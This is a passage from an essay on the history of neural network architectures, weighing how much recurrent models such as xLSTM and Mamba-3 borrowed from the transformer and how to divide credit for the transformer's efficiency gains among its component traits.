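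Hybrids partly reverse the 2017 decision to drop recurrence. Like the translation systems of 2014, they combine recurrence with attention, although the new kind of recurrence is much easier to train in parallel. Attention has been harder to remove. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) notes that architectures without full attention compete well at small sizes, but that many large, efficient models still keep some full attention. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) attributes this to the fixed-size memory of the layers that replace it. The recurrent layers save money, and *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that they also help build the queries that the attention layers use to look things up.

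### Evidence from a world that has transformers

None of these networks shows directly what would have happened without the transformer, because their designers had transformers to copy. To scale xLSTM to 7 billion parameters, Beck and colleagues replaced its earlier block with the standard transformer arrangement, including SwiGLU and RMSNorm. This change made a smaller model train 3.5 times as fast. They also rearranged the gates so that they could use methods developed for transformers to divide the work among chips. Mamba-3 uses Llama's layout and a trick from rotary position encoding.

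Because of this borrowing, recurrent networks are better than they would have been without the transformer, but perhaps not by much. Residual connections, normalisation and gated units all existed before the transformer, so researchers could have added them to recurrent networks anyway. Merrill and colleagues trace the gating that allows parallel computation in recurrent networks partly to a paper by Bradbury and colleagues from 2017, the year the transformer was published.

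Recurrent networks have also had much less tuning than transformers, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Someone could narrow the uncertainty by building the best possible recurrent network from techniques published before June 2017, training it with today's data and chips, and measuring how it scales. Gundlach and colleagues ran a modest version of this experiment with a single-layer LSTM.

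### How many inventions is a transformer?

The efficiency comparison lists the change from LSTM to transformer in a single row, while a family tree would list a dozen or so traits from different papers. Both are fair descriptions of the same event. If six traits, such as self-attention, multiple heads and residual connections, separated the two networks and contributed equally, a 352-fold gain would be the product of six gains of about 2.7-fold each. The same change can therefore be counted as one revolution or as six good but unremarkable improvements.

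Dividing the credit equally among the six traits is arbitrary, because multiple heads are useless without attention and residual connections matter mainly in deep networks. To measure each trait's contribution properly, someone would have to train networks with all 64 combinations of the traits at several budgets. Even then, the credit would depend on the order in which the traits were added, as it did with data and models in Patel and Han's experiment. If a network works well only when all six are present, the first five appear to contribute nothing and the last gets all the credit. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes in rare jumps between long periods of refinement, but the parts could still have accumulated gradually before a jump in performance, if the 2017 paper supplied the last ones needed.

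The size of the jump also depends on when one measures it. By the same extrapolation, the transformer's advantage was only about 77-fold at the budgets of 2017.

Architecture names can also mislead. People call both the 2017 network and Olmo 3 transformers, so a catalogue of named architectures, such as Spiro's, would miss most of the changes between them. The name xLSTM suggests a descendant of the LSTM, and its gates and fixed-size memory support that, but its blocks, heads, queries and keys came through the transformer. xLSTM matched the transformer on prediction error at 7 billion parameters. This means that the LSTM line caught up if xLSTM counts as an LSTM, but if it counts as a modified transformer, the result shows only that one more part of the 2017 design was replaceable.
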